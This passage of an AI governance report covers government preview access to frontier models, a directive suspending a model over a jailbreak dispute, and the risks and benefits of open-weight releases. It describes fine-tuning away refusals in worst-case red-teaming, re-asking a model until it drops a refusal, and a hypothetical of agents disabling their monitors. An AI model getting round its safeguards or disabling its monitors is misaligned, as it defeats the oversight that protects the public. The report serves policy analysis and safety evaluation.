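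A regulator may have more trouble getting this kind of cooperation. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it can use what it learns against them. Developers have less to fear from an institute without enforcement powers, but they can end the arrangement whenever they like.

### The preview order and the Fable directive

The US government has also sought early access to models for a purpose other than checking safety claims. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers may then give the government access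 for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and officials can help choose those partners.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer criticised the order for leaving companies to decide whether to release powerful models.

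Ten days later, the administration showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. RUSI reports that the reasons for the order included national security and a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards.

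The directive shows why a company might hesitate to join the government's preview scheme. A developer that tells officials about a weakness may be giving them a reason to shut its product down. The directive doesn't show whether previews work, because the scheme had probably not started when Anthropic released Fable. Officials had until 1 August to design it.

There is a good argument that officials should be able to do this. If a model has a flaw that endangers the public, somebody needs the power to stop its use quickly, and an evaluator such as METR can only publish a warning. This directive also affected decisions, as oversight is supposed to.

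Outsiders could not judge whether the flaw justified the response, because the US government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspending a model. The order's threshold is also classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the Commission's powers to request access.

The directive also made independent checking harder when people most needed it. As worded, it covered the British institute's staff and every foreign safety researcher, however well vetted. An exception for evaluators would have let them test the disputed jailbreak and give a second opinion.

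### The case for telling governments more

Governments can compel AI developers to answer their questions. The Commission's requests show why this power is useful, since the AI Office had already seen what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and found it wasn't enough.

Governments also have secure facilities and legal access to secrets that private evaluators lack. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that nobody can fully study a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A private evaluator could ask a model questions about bomb design, but might have no lawful way to check the answers.

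A government that receives reports from every developer can notice patterns that one company would miss. If three companies each report one agent that disabled its monitor, each company may treat its own case as an oddity, but an official who reads all three reports has reason to look for a common cause.

Public officials also have a better claim than a private group to decide what risks a society should accept, because voters can replace a government but have no say over who runs METR or OpenAI. This argument is strongest when legislators define officials' powers openly and courts can review how officials use them, and fairly weak when the threshold is classified.

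### Leaks, expertise and the state's own interests

Secrets shared with a government can also leak. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept security plans that chemical plants had submitted under federal rules. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took data, but warned the companies that the hackers might have seen it. The risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If five agencies hold the same report, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

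Expertise varies a lot between agencies. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was skilled, but California and Illinois send their incident reports to emergency management agencies, which have far more experience with natural disasters than with AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even specialists find it hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. An agency that can't interpret a risk summary may file it without acting on it, and the company can still truthfully say that it informed the government.

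Political use is a more serious danger, because it can make even a sound decision look suspect. Before the Fable directive, Anthropic had fought the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. This history doesn't show that the directive was retaliation, but without published criteria, Anthropic's customers had no good way to rule that out.

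Governments also want to use these models. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) notes that faster adoption of advanced AI is a stated aim of both the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later. The NSA decides which models the order covers, and it also carries out cyber operations. A month of exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws could help the agency repair American systems or break into foreign ones.

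The NSA's record gives some reason for concern. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to exploit it. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool, and criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hospitals and businesses around the world. The June order calls for confidentiality and limits on use, but those limits are not public.

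RUSI warns that giving the government early access can bring a developer contracts and an advantage over competitors, and that a company negotiating alone is easier to pressure. A developer that hopes to sell to the military may give officials generous access to its model and be slow to object when they use it for something other than testing.

These objections are much stronger for some disclosures than for others. An incident report or an unredacted audit gives officials evidence without giving them a new capability, so fear of military use is a poor reason to withhold it. Early access to a model that is good at cyberattacks does give them a new capability, but that access could go to a testing institute instead of an agency that conducts such attacks, under published rules on who may use the model and for what. The institute would still need a way to warn the NSA about a dangerous model,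 but it could send its findings without handing over the model.

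## Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives officials, researchers, competitors and criminals the same access on the same day, and cannot later withdraw it. Nobody has to apply, and no contract lets the developer redact their findings. Someone who downloads the weights may still learn less about the company than an Illinois auditor will.

### Open weights and open source

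An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. That definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The licence must also allow any use.

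Most prominent open-weight models are not fully open source. Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026 under its own licence, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes as generous but not open source. According to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (2026), the French developer Mistral planned a custom licence for Mistral Large 4. Some research groups publish nearly everything. For their study *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released small models along with the training data and code.

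Someone who downloads Ergo has white-box access to it, which is more access than most contracted evaluators get to a closed model. But the files contain no record of the training data or of Amazon's conduct.

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders check some of the developer's claims but not others. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyberattack requests taken from three published test sets, and anyone with the weights can repeat that measurement. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking if the company had not removed some of the training data. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this, because the company used a private test and did not release the version trained on the full data.

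### The gap to the closed frontier

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against other open-weight models and some closed ones. The table includes one public programming test, DeepSWE, and two private tests that Amazon built from its own work. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Number of weights | Weights released | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (private) | Ultra Long Horizon (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
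| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | Early November 2026 | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1 December 2026 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Late October 2026 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | No | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Undisclosed | No | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |

Kimi beats both closed models on the public test but falls well behind them on the private ones, especially on the longest tasks. Ergo's lead over Kimi on Amazon's own tests deserves some suspicion, and KIberblick notes that an independent index gives Kimi 47 points and Ergo 38. But a bias towards Ergo can't explain why Kimi trails Anthropic's models.

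Estimates of the gap in months vary in the same way. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of 4 months on its general index since January 2026, and an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyberattack skills. The estimates from private tests are probably more accurate, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

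### The case for release

Advocates of open weights usually argue that release makes independent research possible, lets others reproduce results, increases competition, and spreads power more widely.

The premise about research has the most support. Che and colleagues' tests of unlearning and the AuditBench experiment both depended on the open weights of Meta's Llama models, and neither group needed Meta's approval. Open weights are less useful for checking claims about closed models, because a result from a Llama model with 8 billion weights may not hold for Claude. They also don't help with questions about training data, so O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch to find out what happens when a developer removes dangerous material from that data.

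The premise about reproducibility is also strong, because a closed developer can change or withdraw a model after researchers publish results about it. With open weights, two laboratories can confirm that they are studying the same model, however old it is, by comparing digital fingerprints of their files.

There is good evidence that open models are cheaper, which is one sign of competition. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several of them in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. But these were hacking tasks, and the low price is available to attackers as well as defenders.

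The premise about power is harder to assess, because open weights make users less dependent on a company but give them little influence over it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access. A hospital running an open model on its own servers would have kept its access. But people who download a model have no say in how the developer trains the next one or whether the developer publishes it.

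Security teams have a more specific reason to want this independence, because a closed model's filters may refuse legitimate defensive work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the risk assessment group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The incident shows that an open model can help a defender, but not that defenders gain more than attackers do. Access programmes for vetted security teams could meet some of the same need, though a company under attack can't wait long for approval.

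### The case against release

The case against release also depends on a few separate claims, and all of them are largely true.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. When OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent, every user got the fix. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

Users can also train the safeguards away. Mistral's 96.6% refusal rate applies to the model as published, and any user with modest skills can lower it. Researchers have tried to make models resist such tampering, with limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Sometimes attackers don't need to fine-tune. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro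 occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times.

Hosting companies could still watch for some misuse of released models. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so most people would rent it from such a company. But a criminal can choose a host that doesn't monitor use, and a well-funded group can buy its own servers. The need for a host also shrinks with time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match a frontier model's performance within a year or less of its release.

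These problems matter only if the model can do something dangerous, and some open models now can. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

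In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, which they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers had usually judged open-weight releases by how often the model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights.

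They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The work had three parts:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities survived.
2. They trained it on biology with a web browser. Some of the material consisted of laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
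3. They trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a programming environment.

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss altered for biology with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. Altered gpt-oss also did worse than o3 at hacking.

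On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model performed, on average, about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a much better test than counting refusals. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models and so probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. The main weakness is that the test covered only what OpenAI could do with the methods of 2025, and attackers will still have the weights when better tools, fine-tuning methods and data become available. OpenAI also judged its own release, although anyone can now download the model and try to make it more dangerous than OpenAI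 did.

### Filtering the training data

If users can undo any safeguard added at the end of training, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology scores.

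O'Brien and colleagues filtered more aggressively. They searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

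Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about dangerous subjects. The filtered models knew much less about those subjects and performed equally well on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

That is impressive next to other defences, but it is still a cheap attack. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so the total is:

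6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the training in about nine hours. A serious attacker could afford far more computing time, but finding the right text and knowing whether the training had worked might be harder than paying for the chip.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second defence against this, but an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied documents beat every defence they tested. Filtering therefore protects best against someone who doesn't already know where to find the information.

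Removing dangerous material from the training data may work less well for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before training the version it would publish. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth (9.5 of 57.2 points), so most of the new hacking ability probably came from material Moonshot did not want to remove.

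### Marginal risk

As with other disclosures, the harm of a release depends on what criminals could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the added harm marginal risk, and measure it against what closed models and older technology already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. The table applies them to the Firefox attacks.

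| Step | The Firefox case |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal studies a published fix and attacks users who have not received it yet |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled people can already do this, and a closed model may help anyone who gets past its filters |
| Assess existing defences | Automatic updates, and filters on closed models |
| Find evidence of the added risk | GLM-5.3 built attacks for about $1,000 each; nobody has shown what the same criminal could do without it |
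| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Browser makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Epoch AI's researchers may be more skilled than most criminals |

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people often disagreed because those people had looked at different steps. The Firefox result improves the evidence for one step, but it measures what an open model can do, whereas marginal risk is how much more criminals could do with the model than without it.

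### If an equivalent model will be open in six months

Suppose that publishing a model would lead to two extra serious cyberattacks a month, and that another company will publish an equally capable model in six months whatever happens. Publishing now would cause 12 extra attacks, because after six months criminals would have an equivalent model anyway.

The same reasoning reduces the benefits, because researchers would also have had an equivalent model in six months. Advocates of release sometimes discount only the harm.

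The result also depends heavily on the word "will". If there is only a 50% chance that the other company publishes, and otherwise nobody does for two years, the expected number of extra attacks rises to 30:

(0.5 × 6 × 2) + (0.5 × 24 × 2) = 30

A deeper objection is that each release helps make the next one seem inevitable. Suppose company A could publish a model now, company B in six months and company C in 18 months, and that criminals would use such a model for two extra attacks a month. A publishes and attributes 12 attacks to its release, because B would have published six months later anyway. B then publishes and attributes none to its own release, because A's model is already available. If both had held back, criminals would have had to wait 18 months for C's model, and there would have been 36 fewer attacks. Both companies calculated correctly, but together they counted only 12 of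 those 36 attacks.

Comparing each new model with the best existing one has a similar flaw, because small gains can add up. The altered gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI could reasonably call a small step. Ten releases, each 4 points better than the last, would add 40 points, even though each developer could call its own contribution marginal.

Moonshot's cuts show how a developer can avoid adding to this process. By its own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test. The cuts brought Kimi K3.1 Pro below that score, which it would otherwise have beaten. But V4.1-Flash was already far more capable than Kimi K3.

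How much the objection matters depends on who is deciding. Amazon's comparison includes eight open-weight models and leaves out DeepSeek's, so one company that withholds its weights will usually change little unless its model is well ahead. A government, or a group of companies able to agree, could affect many releases at once and should consider their combined effect. Developers can also add a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by checking whether the model reached "High" risk, as well as whether it advanced the open frontier.

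### Positions from 2023 and 2024

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of open source. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

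These positions were compatible, since the 2023 paper was mostly about future models and the government was deciding what to do about current ones. Some of those future models now exist. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, but stalled well before the end.

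The evidence has also improved. In 2024 nobody had published a worst-case study like OpenAI's, and AISI had not released its comparison of open and closed models. But some of the actions available in 2024 now look weaker. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so American restrictions on publishing weights would leave those models available. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk did not appear to cover open-source models.

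### Options between closed and open

A developer can offer a model through an interface before releasing its weights. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights of Large 4. Moonshot AI opened access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

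Delaying the release of the weights gives outsiders a chance to find a serious flaw while the developer can still fix it for everyone. But Mistral continued to train Large 4 during the preview, and its score on one programming test rose from 28% to 41%. People who tested the preview had therefore examined a weaker model than the one Mistral published. A better procedure would be to freeze the final weights before starting the preview.

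Delaying release also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives anyone who can use the closed ones a warning period. Two or three weeks may be enough to fix a browser, but probably not to update a hospital's old equipment, so the length of the delay should depend on how long the relevant defence takes.

Releasing the weights to vetted holders risks a leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, and a controlled interface would be enough for most researchers. Release makes more sense for a few recipients with strong security, such as a government testing institute that can't show the developer its test questions.

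A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep its best one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version and publishing the largest about nine months later. Researchers can develop methods on small models, though these may lack the behaviour that worries people most in large ones.

Releasing the weights of older models may offer the best balance of benefits and risks. Once better open models exist, an old model adds little to what criminals can do. Researchers could study a real commercial model and repeat published work on it. The developer would reveal some of its design to competitors, and attackers might use the old model to find weaknesses that its successors share. Both drawbacks usually shrink as the model ages.

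Developers might instead publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, suggests limiting every model's ability to help people evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It suggests that developers could offer other abilities, such as designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots, at different levels of access. This division is sensible, but the filtering experiments suggest that developers can't yet remove an ability from open weights and be confident that nobody will restore it.

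### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

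The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

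These rules would not end open releases from China, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights almost three weeks after the draft appeared. But the exemption covers technology that is already public, and a future model would need a licence if it contained restricted technology. Beijing could slow the supply of open models by refusing or delaying licences. If a developer elsewhere justifies a release by saying an equivalent model will soon be open anyway, it is partly predicting Chinese export policy.
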